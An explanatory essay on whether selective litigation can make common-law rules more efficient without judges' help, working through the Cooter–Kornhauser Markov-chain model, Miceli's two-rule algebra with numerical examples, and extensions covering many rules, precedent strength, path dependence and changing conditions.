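# Whether litigation can improve law without competent judges

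## The question and the background it needs

Common law is the body of legal rules that courts, rather than legislatures, build up by deciding lawsuits between private parties. When a judge decides a dispute over an accident or a contract, later judges use the ruling as a guide in similar disputes, and over generations these rulings form a law of accidents and a law of contracts. Cooter and Kornhauser (1980), in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges*, asked how much of the quality of such law has to come from the judges. If judges could not tell a good rule from a bad one and did not try to, could the rules still improve simply because people fight over some rules in court more often than over others?

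Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser work in law and economics, the field that applies economic theory to legal rules. Their question came out of a debate that had been going on in that field for about seven years.

### Posner's hypothesis

The legal scholar Richard Posner started the argument in 1973, with the first edition of his textbook on the economic analysis of law. He claimed that the common law tends toward efficient rules, meaning, for now, rules that waste as little as possible. In *The Economic Approach to Law* (2003), a chapter of the sixth edition, he holds that the common law makes most sense as a system for maximizing society's wealth, though he thinks it highly unlikely that every doctrine is efficient, given how hard the questions are. Judges seldom mention economics in their opinions, but he suspects that many doctrines rest on "inarticulate gropings toward efficiency".

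*Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules* (Miceli 2010) quotes Posner's explanation of why judges would grope toward efficiency: they can do little to change how society divides its wealth, so they might as well increase it. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998), a survey of the field, adds that the courts insulate judges so well from personal interest and pressure groups that efficiency is nearly the only thing left for them to decide by.

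Rubin reports that economists found this unconvincing because it amounts to saying that judges have a taste for efficiency, and economists prefer not to explain behaviour by tastes. He also notes that when economists argue that markets are efficient, they show that a process, competition, leads to efficient outcomes, rather than checking whether each consumer spends money correctly. Posner had doctrines that looked efficient to him but no comparable process to explain them. He later conceded this gap in a line Rubin quotes at the start of the survey, calling judicial behaviour "a mystery that is also an embarrassment" for the economic analysis of law.

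Willing judges might also lack the knowledge. Rubin cites Gillian Hadfield, who argued in 1992 that judges see only a biased sample of possible cases, and Peter Aranson, who argued in the same year that finding efficient rules takes the same calculations as central planning. (Rubin is not much moved by this kind of complaint. He had answered an earlier version of it by remarking that it would count against claims of efficiency everywhere in economics, not only in law.)

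In 1977 Rubin and George Priest, in separate papers, proposed a process that could improve law without wise judges. They argued that self-interested litigants take worse rules to court more often than better ones, a tendency called selective litigation, which gives judges more chances to overturn the worse rules. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, describes how interest then moved from the wisdom of judges to the behaviour of litigants. Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, notes that neither Rubin nor Priest worked out where this process would leave the law. Cooter and Kornhauser worked this out and found that when judges favour neither rule, selective litigation raises the share of better rules but, except under special conditions, never eliminates the worse ones.

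### Precedent, settlement and trial

In Posner's example, a careless hunter shoots a man, who then sues him. The two of them care only about who pays for the injury. For everyone else, the injury is in the past, and the ruling matters because other hunters learn from it what carelessness will cost them. A ruling that later courts treat as authority in similar cases is a precedent.

A judge who hears a case under an existing rule can uphold the rule or overrule it. The model in Miceli's 2008 paper has two rules for accidents. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm; under no liability, the victim bears it. Upholding strict liability means finding for the plaintiff, the person who sues. Overruling it means finding for the defendant and replacing it with no liability. Real courts have other options. They can "distinguish" a precedent by holding that it does not cover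 the facts of the case. A ruling can also strengthen or weaken a precedent without replacing it, an objection William Landes and Posner raised in 1979 to the earliest of these models. The two-rule model omits these options, but it does require that precedent bind imperfectly, since judges who always followed precedent would never change the rule.

Most disputes never reach a ruling. Suppose a plaintiff claims $10,000, both sides give the plaintiff a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $1,000. The plaintiff expects to gain $4,000 from a trial (half of $10,000, less costs), and the defendant expects to lose $6,000. Any payment between those two sums leaves both better off than a trial would, so they have good reason to settle. If the plaintiff instead puts the chance of winning at 80 per cent while the defendant still puts it at 50, the plaintiff expects to gain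 $7,000 from a trial. The defendant would pay at most $6,000 to avoid one, so they go to court. Rubin traces this reasoning to a 1971 model by Landes, in which the parties settle whenever the plaintiff expects to gain less from trial than the defendant expects to lose.

In a settlement, one side pays, the other drops the claim, and no judge rules on the law. A settled case therefore cannot change a legal rule, however bad the rule or large the payment. In Miceli's accident model, a rule changes in a given period only if an accident happens, the parties fail to settle, and the judge overrules the rule. Otherwise, the rule carries over to the next period.

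Judges therefore have less control over the law than their power to overrule suggests, because no judge, good or bad, can overrule a rule that nobody litigates. Miceli points out in the 2010 paper that even the United States Supreme Court, which can turn cases away, cannot determine the pool of cases it chooses from.

### What "better" means

In this literature, economists call a legal rule efficient when it keeps the total cost to society as low as possible. For accidents, the total includes both the harm done and the money spent on preventing it. In an example from Miceli's 2010 paper, an injurer can prevent an accident by spending $100 on a safety measure. Without the measure, there is a one-in-four chance of an accident that costs the victim $500. The expected loss is $125, so the measure is worth taking. If the accident would cost the victim only $300, the expected loss is $75, and the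 measure would be a waste. Some accidents are therefore efficient, in the sense that preventing them would cost more than the expected loss.

That example compares precautions, but the same figures can be used to compare rules, as the models do. Miceli's two accident rules are strict liability and no liability. With a possible loss of $500, strict liability leads the injurer to spend $100 on the precaution, since the alternative is an expected bill of at least $125. Under no liability, the injurer has no reason to spend anything, and society bears the expected $125, so strict liability is better by $25. With a possible loss of $300, the injurer skips the precaution under either rule, and the expected harm is $75. But strict liability also brings lawsuits. If each lawsuit costs the two sides a combined $40, the expected total under strict liability is $85, and no liability is better by $10.

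Which rule is better depends on facts about the activity that can be hard to get. In his survey, Rubin warns that conclusions about efficiency often depend on costs that nobody has measured, and that some doctrines Posner praises may be inefficient if his guesses about those costs are wrong. One example is the long-running comparison of strict liability with negligence, under which injurers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Posner argued in 1972 that negligence keeps accident costs lower. But a railroad that takes reasonable care on every train pays for none of the remaining accidents, so, as Miceli notes, it may run too many trains. Posner later acknowledged this.

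The random-process models avoid this difficulty by assumption. The modeller stipulates that a better rule, G, has a lower total social cost than a competing worse rule, B, and asks how litigation affects them. From here on, "better" means only that a rule has a lower total social cost.

Many people think efficiency is the wrong goal for law, or at least not the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* separates Posner's claim that common-law rules are efficient from his claim that they ought to be, and reports that the second set off a fierce controversy in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Posner used "efficiency" to mean maximizing the total amount people would be willing to pay, while some later writers meant Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An obvious worry about using a total is that it doesn't reflect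 who bears the cost. In the $300 case above, the total is $10 better without liability, but the victim bears the whole loss.

Posner also concedes that "there is more to justice than economics". American law forbids the sale of babies for adoption and does not let convicts choose dangerous medical experiments over prison, and he does not think it obvious that permitting either would be inefficient. The models' arithmetic works for any standard that ranks one rule above the other, but the reason for expecting people to litigate the worse rule more often depends on the standard. Rubin and Priest derived that reason from the extra costs that an inefficient rule imposes on the parties. An unjust rule that imposes no extra costs does not give the parties that incentive to litigate.

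### Markov chains

Cooter and Kornhauser treated legal change as a Markov chain, a random process that moves among a fixed set of states. The chance of each move depends only on the present state.

Suppose, for example, that a thousand people each travel to work by bus or bicycle. Of those who take the bus one day, 30 per cent switch to the bicycle the next, while 10 per cent of those who cycle switch to the bus. These percentages never change, and they don't depend on how anyone travelled on earlier days.

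If all thousand people start on the bus, 300 cycle the next day. The day after, 270 of those still cycle and 210 of the 700 bus riders join them, which makes 480. The number of cyclists then rises to 588 and about 653, with smaller gains each day. It approaches 750 because at that point 10 per cent of the cyclists (75 people) switch to the bus each day and 30 per cent of the 250 bus riders (also 75 people) switch to cycling. A steady state is a set of shares that further moves leave unchanged on average. In this one, 150 people still change their means of transport every day.

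If we change one number, so that nobody who takes up cycling ever goes back, the bus still loses 30 per cent of its riders a day but gains none. After ten days fewer than 30 of the thousand are left on it, and eventually there are none. Cycling has become an absorbing state, which the process can enter but not leave.

The commuter example can be applied to law by replacing the thousand people with a thousand jurisdictions, each of which has either G or B in force. (Miceli's 2008 paper suggests using many jurisdictions, though the thousand could also be separate questions of law.) A jurisdiction moves from B to G when somebody litigates B to judgment and the judge replaces it, and it moves from G to B in the same way. A rule is absorbing if a jurisdiction that adopts it never switches to the other. The percentages are still assumed to be constant, which is a strong assumption because it means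 judges are just as likely to overturn a rule in the fiftieth year as in the first.

### Improvement and convergence

Law improves when the better rule's share rises, and it converges when that share reaches 100% and stays there. It is easy to mistake improvement for convergence, and much of the dispute about whether litigation makes law efficient comes from this mistake.

Let cycling stand for G and keep the original percentages. If 100 of a thousand jurisdictions begin with the better rule, litigation will raise that number toward 750, a very large improvement that no judge need have intended. The jurisdictions do not converge on the better rule, because about 250 still have the worse rule at any date, including some that had the better rule a year earlier and lost it. If the better rule is in force everywhere at the start, the same process lowers the number from 1,000 to 750. Whether litigation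 improves the law thus depends partly on how good the law was to begin with.

Rubin and Priest gave a reason to think that a jurisdiction under B is more likely to move than a jurisdiction under G. That puts the steady state above one half, at least if judges who hear a case are equally ready to replace either rule, but jurisdictions can still leave G. Rubin's 1982 paper acknowledges that the literature he had helped to start predicts some tendency toward efficiency, which for various reasons will not be complete. Some who believed the law was efficient everywhere rejected the theories for that reason. Rubin thought this was a mistake, because a theory of incomplete improvement can still help predict where the law will be efficient and where it will not. In the 1998 survey he criticizes the whole family of models more strongly, writing that they failed in their original task of explaining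 why the common law is efficient, perhaps because it is less efficient than Posner had supposed. In *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, a later handbook chapter, Depoorter and Rubin accept that a common-law system may tend toward efficiency but deny that anything guarantees it.

The law converges on the better rule only if that rule is absorbing, meaning that courts never abandon it once they adopt it. This requires either that nobody ever litigates the rule to judgment or that judges uphold it every time someone does.

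## Two rules and judges who toss a coin

If people occasionally litigate the better rule and judges do not always uphold it, the law ends up as a mixture of better and worse rules. Rubin describes Cooter and Kornhauser's 1980 model of this as complex. In a 2010 paper, Miceli reduced it to two rules, so a few lines of algebra are enough to find the proportion of each.

The judges in the basic version cannot tell G from B. When a case reaches them, they uphold the existing rule or replace it with the other as if by tossing a coin.

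### One period of litigation

Each of a large number of jurisdictions has either G or B in force, and x is the share that has G at the start of a period. Four probabilities, the same in every jurisdiction and every period, determine how x changes. The litigation rate a_G is the probability that somebody in a jurisdiction with G litigates the rule to judgment during the period, and a_B is the same for B. The overturning probability p_GB is the probability that a judge who hears a case under G replaces G with B, and p_BG is the probability that a judge who hears a case under B replaces B with G.

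The litigation rates already account for settlement. If accidents happen in 60 per cent of periods under B and half of the resulting claims go to trial, a_B is 0.3. A rule can have a low litigation rate because it prevents accidents or because the parties nearly always settle, and the algebra is the same either way.

A jurisdiction can have G in force at the end of the period in three ways, which Miceli lists:

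1. It had G, and nobody litigated it. These jurisdictions make up a share x(1 − a_G) of the total.
2. It had G, somebody litigated it, and the judge upheld it. Their share is x × a_G × (1 − p_GB).
3. It had B, somebody litigated it, and the judge replaced it with G. Their share is (1 − x) × a_B × p_BG.

Adding the three gives the share with G at the start of the next period, x′:

x′ = x(1 − a_G) + x a_G (1 − p_GB) + (1 − x) a_B p_BG

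The first two terms cover every jurisdiction that had G, except those that lost it. The equation therefore simplifies to

x′ = x − x a_G p_GB + (1 − x) a_B p_BG

In words, the new share is the old share, minus the jurisdictions that gave up G, plus the jurisdictions that took it up.

### The steady state

In a steady state, the share is the same at the end of a period as at the start. Writing s_G for both x and x′ leaves only the losses and the gains, which have to be equal:

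s_G a_G p_GB = (1 − s_G) a_B p_BG

Solving this for s_G gives

s_G = a_B p_BG / (a_G p_GB + a_B p_BG)

The numerator of the better rule G's share is the litigation rate of the worse rule B, because a judge can replace B with G only after somebody takes B to court.

With coin-toss judges, both overturning probabilities are one half, and they cancel:

s_G = a_B / (a_G + a_B)

The ratio of jurisdictions with G to jurisdictions with B ends up at a_B / a_G. If people litigate B three times as often as G, then G ends up three times as common. For G to end up 99 times as common, they would have to litigate B 99 times as often, and selective litigation is unlikely to produce so large a difference.

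If people litigate the two rules equally often, each rule ends up in half the jurisdictions, whatever the law was at the start. If they litigate the better rule more often, the worse one predominates. So when judges toss a coin, the better rule has an advantage only if, as the hypothesis assumes, people litigate the worse rule more often.

The overturning probabilities cancel whenever they are equal, so judges who replaced either rule in one case out of ten would produce the same shares as judges who toss a coin, only more slowly. Miceli (2008) gets the same result when half the judges favour plaintiffs and half favour defendants, so that they are unbiased on average.

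The averaging works only if each case has a fresh chance of going to either kind of judge. Suppose instead that every jurisdiction kept one partisan judge forever. As long as people sometimes litigated both rules, the jurisdictions with pro-plaintiff judges would end up with strict liability and the rest with no liability. Half would have each rule, whatever the litigation rates.

### A worked example

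Let a_B be 0.3 and a_G be 0.1. In each period, somebody litigates the rule in 30 per cent of the jurisdictions with B and in 10 per cent of those with G. The coin halves these figures, so 15 per cent of the B jurisdictions switch to G and 5 per cent of the G jurisdictions switch to B. The better rule's share settles at 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 per cent. (The commuters in the earlier example also ended at 75 per cent, because they switched in the same ratio of three to one. They got there faster because they switched twice as often.)

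With these numbers, the equation for the next period becomes

x′ = 0.8x + 0.15

Subtracting 0.75 from both sides shows how fast the share approaches its steady state:

x′ − 0.75 = 0.8(x − 0.75)

If all of a thousand jurisdictions start with B, the number with G rises toward 750. The remaining distance shrinks by a fifth each period, so it halves roughly every three periods. The number with G is 150 after one period, then 270, 366, 443 and 504. It is about 669 after ten periods and about 741 after twenty.

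More litigation makes the law adjust faster but doesn't make it any better. If both litigation rates doubled, the steady state would still be 75 per cent, but the distance from it would shrink to 0.6 of its previous value instead of 0.8.

We can't tell from the model how many years this would take, because a period has no fixed length. In the 2008 paper, Miceli measures time by how often potential injurers and victims meet. Three periods could be three years or thirty, and we could find out which only by counting real lawsuits.

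Coin tosses can produce law that is 75 per cent good even though the rulings are no better than chance. In the steady state, 750 of a thousand jurisdictions have G and 250 have B. In an average period, 75 jurisdictions from each group have a case that goes to judgment. The coin leaves G in force after half of these 150 cases and B after the other half.

A ruling that leaves G in force lasts an average of ten periods before somebody in that jurisdiction litigates again, compared with three and a third for a ruling that leaves B in force. Judges make good and bad rulings equally often, but the good ones last three times as long, so good rulings make up three quarters of the law at any given time.

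The improvement is visible only when we look at which rule is in force in every jurisdiction, including those where nobody has been to court for years. The two rules win equally often, so someone who counted only rulings might reasonably conclude that litigation was doing nothing for the law.

In the 2008 paper, Miceli writes that, with unbiased judges, a rule's steady-state share equals the probability that a case going to trial involves the other rule. That holds if the two rules are equally common, since there are then three trials under B for each trial under G. But in the steady state, G is three times as common as B, so half the trials involve each rule.

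### If nobody litigates the better rule

If a_G is zero, the formula gives G a share of 100 per cent. People still litigate B and the coin sometimes comes up for G, so jurisdictions keep leaving B. None ever leave G, which makes the better rule absorbing. If a_B is still 0.3 and a thousand jurisdictions all start with B, only about eight still have it after thirty periods, and eventually none do.

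The judges are the same as before, and they would overturn G half the time if somebody brought them a case under it. The law converges on G, the better rule, because nobody brings such a case.

The exception requires a_G to be exactly zero. The table below keeps a_B at 0.3 and lowers a_G step by step.

| Litigation rate of G (a_G) | Steady-state share of G | Average time before a jurisdiction with G loses it |
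|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 7 periods |
| 0.1 | 75% | 20 periods |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 200 periods |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 2,000 periods |
| 0 | 100% | never |

A share of 99.7 per cent would satisfy almost anyone in practice, but it is improvement rather than convergence, because jurisdictions never stop losing the better rule, G. Among a thousand jurisdictions, about one loses it every two periods. Any jurisdiction that has G is certain to lose it eventually, because there is a tiny, constant risk of losing it in every period.

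The same exception can favour the worse rule. If people sometimes litigate G but never litigate B, the law converges on B. If they litigate neither, no jurisdiction changes its rule, so the shares stay where they began and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Miceli excludes these cases by assuming that both litigation rates are above zero.

Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, gives a reason to think that some real rules have a litigation rate close to zero. Writing about contract law, he argues that people have nothing to dispute when they can predict exactly what a court would decide. If many pairs of people face similar disputes, the first ruling may clarify the law so well that the rest never go to court.

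Perfect clarity would reduce the litigation rate to zero. But Barzel also holds that perfect prediction costs too much to be worth achieving, so the two sides will sometimes both be too optimistic and go to trial. Greater clarity would not necessarily favour the better rule either, because a clear ruling for B would discourage lawsuits, and so protect B from challenge, for the same reason as a clear ruling for G.

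### What a steady state means for a single court

The 75 per cent in the example can describe many jurisdictions at one time or one jurisdiction over a long time.

Across many jurisdictions, this means about three quarters have G at any given date, though not always the same ones. Of a thousand jurisdictions, about 75 change their rule each period, half in each direction. The total also fluctuates by chance. With only fifty jurisdictions, the number of American states, and if their courts did not influence one another, the number with G would average 37.5 and be between 32 and 43 about 95 per cent of the time.

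The figure means that a single jurisdiction spends about three quarters of its time under G. A fairly typical history might begin with B in force. Somebody challenges B in period 3, and the judge upholds it. Somebody challenges it again in period 7, and this time the judge replaces it with G. Nobody challenges G until period 17, when the judge upholds it, but in period 27 another judge restores B. By then the jurisdiction has spent seven periods under B and twenty under G. On average, it changes its law seven or eight times in a hundred periods.

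Under both descriptions, a lawyer in any one of these jurisdictions would see courts adopt a rule, abandon it and adopt it again, with no sign that the law was settling.

The share of time a jurisdiction spends under G matches the share of jurisdictions under G at any date only because every jurisdiction has the same litigation rates and judges. If half the jurisdictions had the rates in the example and the other half had those rates reversed, the first half would spend 75 per cent of their time under G and the second half 25 per cent. At any date, about 50 per cent of all jurisdictions would be under G, although none would spend half its time under it.

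One real rule has a history that can be compared with this. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, traced the economic loss rule through 461 appellate decisions in construction disputes, made by American state courts between 1970 and 2005. Broadly, the rule keeps people who have lost only money from suing in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongful harm, and leaves them to whatever their contracts provide. The law did not converge to any stable resting point over those 35 years, and it evolved differently in different states. (One of the three authors is the Posner whose hypothesis started the debate.)

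This is evidence against convergence, at least for that rule and that period, but it is weaker evidence for the coin-toss model. States with identical litigation rates would differ at any date by chance alone, but they would also differ if their judges had different preferences. Niblett and colleagues also found that the law depended partly on which legal claims plaintiffs chose to make, a choice the two-rule model leaves out. And if a period in the model corresponds to something like a decade, 35 years would be too short to reach a steady state.

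### What Cooter and Kornhauser concluded

In the two-rule version, selective litigation raises the better rule's share, but the worse rule survives except under special conditions. Miceli reports the same two main results from the 1980 model. Rubin gives much the same account in his encyclopedia entry and adds that Georg von Wangenheim obtained similar results from another model in 1993.

With only two rules and coin-toss judges, the special conditions are that people sometimes litigate B and never litigate G.

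In the example, selective litigation always raises the proportion of better rules compared with what the same judges would produce if both rules were litigated at equal rates, which is 50 per cent instead of 75. The proportion can rise or fall compared with the law's own past, so Miceli's remark that the less-litigated rule will increase in number holds only if that rule starts below its steady-state share.

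He uses the result to explain why American courts still apply negligence to most accidents, whatever first led judges to adopt it. If judges no longer lean either way, he argues, its persistence makes sense if negligence is the efficient rule. But the formula shows only that, with neutral judges, a rule that stays more common than its rival must be one that people litigate less. Concluding that the rule is efficient requires the separate hypothesis that people litigate inefficient rules more, and people could also litigate a rule less for reasons unrelated to its merits.

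Cooter himself later thought the process was too weak. In *Decentralized Law for a Complex Economy* (1996), he wrote that selective litigation and "blind evolution fail to explain the level of efficiency observed in common law", a remark that Barzel quotes. Cooter assumed that the common law is quite efficient. If better rules were in force 95 per cent of the time, for example, people would have to litigate the worse rules 19 times as often as the better ones when judges are neutral.

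Rubin responded to the same gap between the models and Posner's claim by doubting the claim instead. To choose between these views, we would need to know how much of the law is efficient. In 2010, Niblett and colleagues wrote that no one had yet tested empirically whether the common law converges to efficiency in commercial areas.

Barzel objects that Cooter did not consider the kinds of selection he has in mind. In Barzel's account, people who sign contracts foresee that they may end up in court, so they word the contracts to limit what a court could plausibly decide. The disputes they still litigate clear up points on which the law was uncertain. He agrees that judges are unlikely to be the source of the law's efficiency. But his process mainly makes rights clearer, and in the two-rule model clarity can affect the outcome only through the litigation rates. If clearer law reduced lawsuits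 under both rules in the same proportion, the better rule's share would stay at 75 per cent.

Kornhauser's later work gives judges a role again. *Learning the Law Together*, by Cameron and Kornhauser, models a judge who learns a little about the best rule from each case, and in this model the law does converge on that rule.

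## Many rules, strong precedent and changing conditions

The coin-toss example, in which the better rule reached 75 per cent of jurisdictions, assumed that judges had only two rules to choose between and gave no weight to earlier rulings, and that the same rule was always better. Dropping these favourable assumptions mostly makes the result worse, and in one version selective litigation has no effect in the long run.

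### More than two rules

A court deciding who pays for accidents can do more than choose between strict liability and no liability. It can adopt negligence, divide the loss between the parties, or apply strict liability only to dangerous activities. Miceli works with two rules, but his way of counting jurisdictions extends to more. (The extension and its figures are a new calculation, not a result of his.)

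Suppose there are n possible rules. People litigate rule i at rate a_i, and its long-run share is s_i. A judge who hears a case picks the future rule at random from all n, including the one already in force. Let K be the share of all jurisdictions that have a case in a given period. In a steady state, as many jurisdictions leave rule i as adopt it:

s_i a_i (n − 1)/n = (K − s_i a_i)/n

This simplifies to

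s_i a_i = K/n

Since K/n is the same for every rule, each rule's share is proportional to 1/a_i.

If there is one good rule with a litigation rate of 0.1 and nine bad rules with a rate of 0.3, 1/a is 10 for the good rule and 3⅓ for each bad one, or 40 in total. The good rule therefore ends up in 10/40, or 25 per cent, of jurisdictions. That is three times the share of any single bad rule, and more than the 10 per cent it would have if people litigated all ten rules equally often. But three quarters of jurisdictions now have a bad rule, compared with one quarter in the two-rule example, even though the litigation rates are the same.

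The good rule did so well in the two-rule example because a judge who threw out the bad rule had only the good one to replace it with. With ten rules, only one of them good, a judge who replaces a bad rule at random picks another bad one eight times out of nine. Selective litigation helps to remove bad rules, but it doesn't help judges choose a good replacement. For the good rule to reach 75 per cent against nine rivals, people would have to litigate each rival 27 times as often as the good rule.

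In practice, judges choose among the few rules that lawyers propose rather than from every conceivable rule. If the judge instead tosses a coin between the existing rule and one randomly chosen challenger, the rules' long-run shares are the same, but the law takes longer to reach them. The good rule does better if lawyers propose it more often than the others, but then the lawyers are supplying knowledge that the judges lack.

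The 25 per cent figure can also overstate how bad the law is, because some bad rules are much worse than others. If people litigate three rules, ordered from least to most costly, at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the rules' shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The total cost to society can fall substantially even where the best rule is uncommon.

Much stronger selection would overcome the problem of many rules. In *Introduction to Spin & Lattice Models in the Social Sciences*, Kenton Yee of Columbia University (2018) describes a model in which people always litigate the least efficient precedent first, and the court gives it a new level of efficiency at random. A simplified version has three levels: low, medium and high. A random ruling improves a low precedent two times out of three, and if the precedent stays low, somebody litigates it again at once. The low precedents disappear, then the medium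 ones. After that, no more than one precedent at a time is below the top level, even if there are thousands.

Judges who rule at random thus produce almost perfect law, but only because every lawsuit challenges the worst precedent in the system. That condition is far stricter than a three-to-one difference in litigation rates.

Yee's full model gives a less optimistic result, because precedents affect one another. A new ruling on traffic law, for instance, can change what counts as reasonable care in an accident case. Yee arranges the precedents in a ring, and each ruling randomly resets the litigated precedent and its two neighbours. Litigation over one precedent can therefore replace a good precedent next to it with a worse one. The law retains a mix of better and worse precedents, a state Yee calls "smeared" efficiency.

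### Does precedent change only the speed?

Precedent strength, β, is the probability that a judge who dislikes the existing rule follows it anyway. A coin-toss judge dislikes the existing rule half the time, so the chance of overturning it is (1 − β)/2. At β = 0.9, this is 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when precedent has no force (β = 0).

The reduction is the same for both rules, so it cancels out of the steady-state formula. In the appendix to his 2010 paper, Miceli proves this for any pair of overturning probabilities, as long as precedent does not bind judges completely. In the example with litigation rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the better rule still ends up in 75 per cent of jurisdictions. But the distance from the steady state now shrinks by 2 per cent a period instead of 20, so it takes about 34 periods to halve instead of about 3. If a thousand jurisdictions start with the worse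 rule, about 249 have the better one after twenty periods, compared with 741 when β is zero.

In the 2008 paper, Miceli repeats the claim that precedent affects how fast the law changes but not its direction. This is correct if precedent does not affect how often people go to court. But in the 2008 model it does, and putting numbers into his equations shows that the steady state moves.

Let δ be the share of judges who prefer no liability. Under strict liability, plaintiffs win before every judge who prefers that rule and before the others when they follow precedent. Under no liability, they win only when a judge who prefers strict liability departs from precedent. Their chances of winning are therefore

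w_SL = (1 − δ) + δβ

w_NL = (1 − δ)(1 − β)

A better chance of winning makes a trial more attractive to plaintiffs, so fewer of them settle. In Miceli's settlement model, the probability that an accident leads to a trial is

T = 1 − C/(wM)

where C is the two sides' combined trial costs and M is the largest possible loss. If half the judges prefer each rule and accidents are equally common under both, the long-run share of strict liability is T_NL/(T_NL + T_SL). Precedent strength does not appear in this last formula, which is why Miceli concludes that it has no influence on the outcome. But both trial rates depend on it.

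The table uses a largest loss of 100 and combined trial costs of 10. The figures are new arithmetic from his equations.

| Precedent strength (β) | Plaintiff's chance under strict liability | Plaintiff's chance under no liability | Accidents that go to trial under strict liability | Accidents that go to trial under no liability | Long-run share of strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
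| 0.3 | 65% | 35% | 85% | 71% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 88% | 50% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 15% | 88% | 33% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 10% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

Raising β from 0 to 0.6 lowers the figure for strict liability from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent. Plaintiffs under strict liability become confident enough to go to court, which gives judges more chances to overturn the rule that favours plaintiffs. Plaintiffs under no liability mostly settle, so the no-liability rule faces fewer challenges.

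At β = 0.8, even a plaintiff with the largest possible loss expects to win only 10 at trial, which is no more than the combined costs. Every case under no liability therefore settles, which makes the rule absorbing, and the law converges on it. The judges are evenly divided throughout, and the law would converge on no liability even if it were the worse rule.

These shares assume equal accident rates under the two rules. But stronger precedent also makes injurers more careful under strict liability and less careful under no liability, which pushes the shares the other way. At β = 0.6, strict liability's share would recover to 50 per cent if accidents were 1.75 times as common under no liability, so the direction of the shift depends on the activity. At β = 0.8, no difference in accident rates would raise strict liability's share, because none of the accidents under no liability reach a judge.

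In the top row of the table, where β is zero, judges ignore precedent, so plaintiffs have the same chance of winning under either rule and nobody has a reason to behave differently. Accident rates and trial rates are therefore the same under both rules, and there is no selective litigation. The coin-toss model takes different litigation rates as given, but in a model that explains those rates, they differ only if judges give some weight to precedent.

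### Failed challenges

In Miceli's models, a rule that survives one challenge is just as vulnerable to the next. Landes and Posner argued instead, in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (a 1978 working paper that became their 1979 article), that each decision upholding a rule adds a precedent in its favour and makes the next challenge harder to win.

Landes and Posner criticized Priest's assumption that judges produce efficient rulings in a constant proportion, whatever earlier courts had decided. They assumed instead that rulings depend on the balance of precedents, so where most precedents support an inefficient rule, most new rulings will too. If people litigate inefficient rules more often, as Priest believed, those rules gain supporting precedents faster than efficient rules do. In Landes and Posner's illustration, selective litigation lowers the average efficiency of the law from 0.5 to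 about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inefficient half of the law falls from 0.25 to 0.125, while the efficient half rises only from 0.75 to 0.80.

The figures illustrate the argument but do not come from a worked-out model, and the argument needs a stronger assumption than the one stated. Suppose 60 per cent of the precedents in some area support the bad rule. If judges then rule for it in 60 per cent of new cases, most rulings favour the bad rule, but the balance stays at 60 to 40 on average. The balance worsens only if judges follow the majority of precedents more than proportionally (here, in more than 60 per cent of new cases). They may well do so, since a lawyer with most of the authority on their side usually expects to win more often than a simple count would suggest, but somebody would have to measure how judges actually rule.

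If failed challenges do strengthen rules enough, many jurisdictions in the coin-toss model can end up with the worse rule permanently. Suppose, as a new example, that the first challenge to any newly adopted rule succeeds half the time, and that each failure halves the next challenger's chance, to a quarter, then an eighth and so on. About 29 per cent of newly adopted rules would then survive every challenge. If all jurisdictions began with the worse rule, about 58 per cent would end up with it permanently and 42 per cent with the better one.

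Those percentages do not depend on the litigation rates, as long as people sometimes litigate both rules. If people litigate the worse rule three times as often, its challenges only happen sooner. The rates therefore affect only how fast the law settles, whereas in the original model they determined where it ended up.

The result depends on letting the chance of success fall toward zero. If the chance never fell below 1 per cent, the better rule would return to 75 per cent, although this would take hundreds of periods. There is some reason to expect such a minimum, because precedents lose authority as they age. Landes and Posner had earlier estimated a depreciation rate of 4 to 5 per cent from citations in federal appellate and Supreme Court opinions. At that slow rate, the precedents protecting a rule would gradually weaken if nobody challenged it for a long time.

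A process is path-dependent when early events influence its outcome long afterwards. Fon, Parisi and Depoorter (2005), in *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change*, examine how plaintiffs' own choices can start such a process and make it work against later plaintiffs. They model courts that follow *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine of precedent used in Louisiana and similar to some in continental Europe. Under this doctrine, a single ruling does not bind later judges, but a consistent line of rulings carries authority. In the model, a claim becomes easier to win once more than half of past rulings have accepted it, and harder once more than half have rejected it.

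A plaintiff with a probability p of winning gains W from a victory, loses L from a defeat, and pays costs C either way. Suing is worthwhile if

pW − (1 − p)L − C > 0

Suppose W is $40,000 and L is $10,000. If suing costs nothing, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 20 per cent. Plaintiffs with a 30 per cent chance will therefore sue and lose seven cases out of ten, and those defeats will count against everyone who brings the same claim later. Costs of $10,000 would deter anyone with less than a 40 per cent chance. Costs of $15,000 would remove the problem, because only plaintiffs with a better than even chance would sue.

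Priest expected high stakes to improve the law by bringing bad rules to court more often. In this model, high stakes can instead attract weak challenges, whose failure protects the existing rule. Conversely, a few early victories may permanently establish a new claim. Fon and colleagues draw no conclusions about social welfare, because a claim's success rate need not reflect whether society is better off allowing it. They also leave common-law precedent, where one leading case can bind later courts, to future work.

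### When the better rule becomes the worse one

The discussion so far has assumed that the better rule stays better, but the facts that make it better can change. In the earlier accident example, strict liability was better when an accident could cost the victim $500, and no liability was better when it could cost only $300. Better medical treatment might reduce the loss from $500 to $300 without any change in the law.

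Suppose the law has reached its steady state when the better rule becomes the worse one. The rule that is now worse is in force in 75 per cent of jurisdictions. If people immediately start to litigate it three times as often as the other rule, the share of jurisdictions with the now better rule rises from 25 per cent toward 75. That share reaches half after about 3 periods if β is zero, and after about 34 if β is 0.9.

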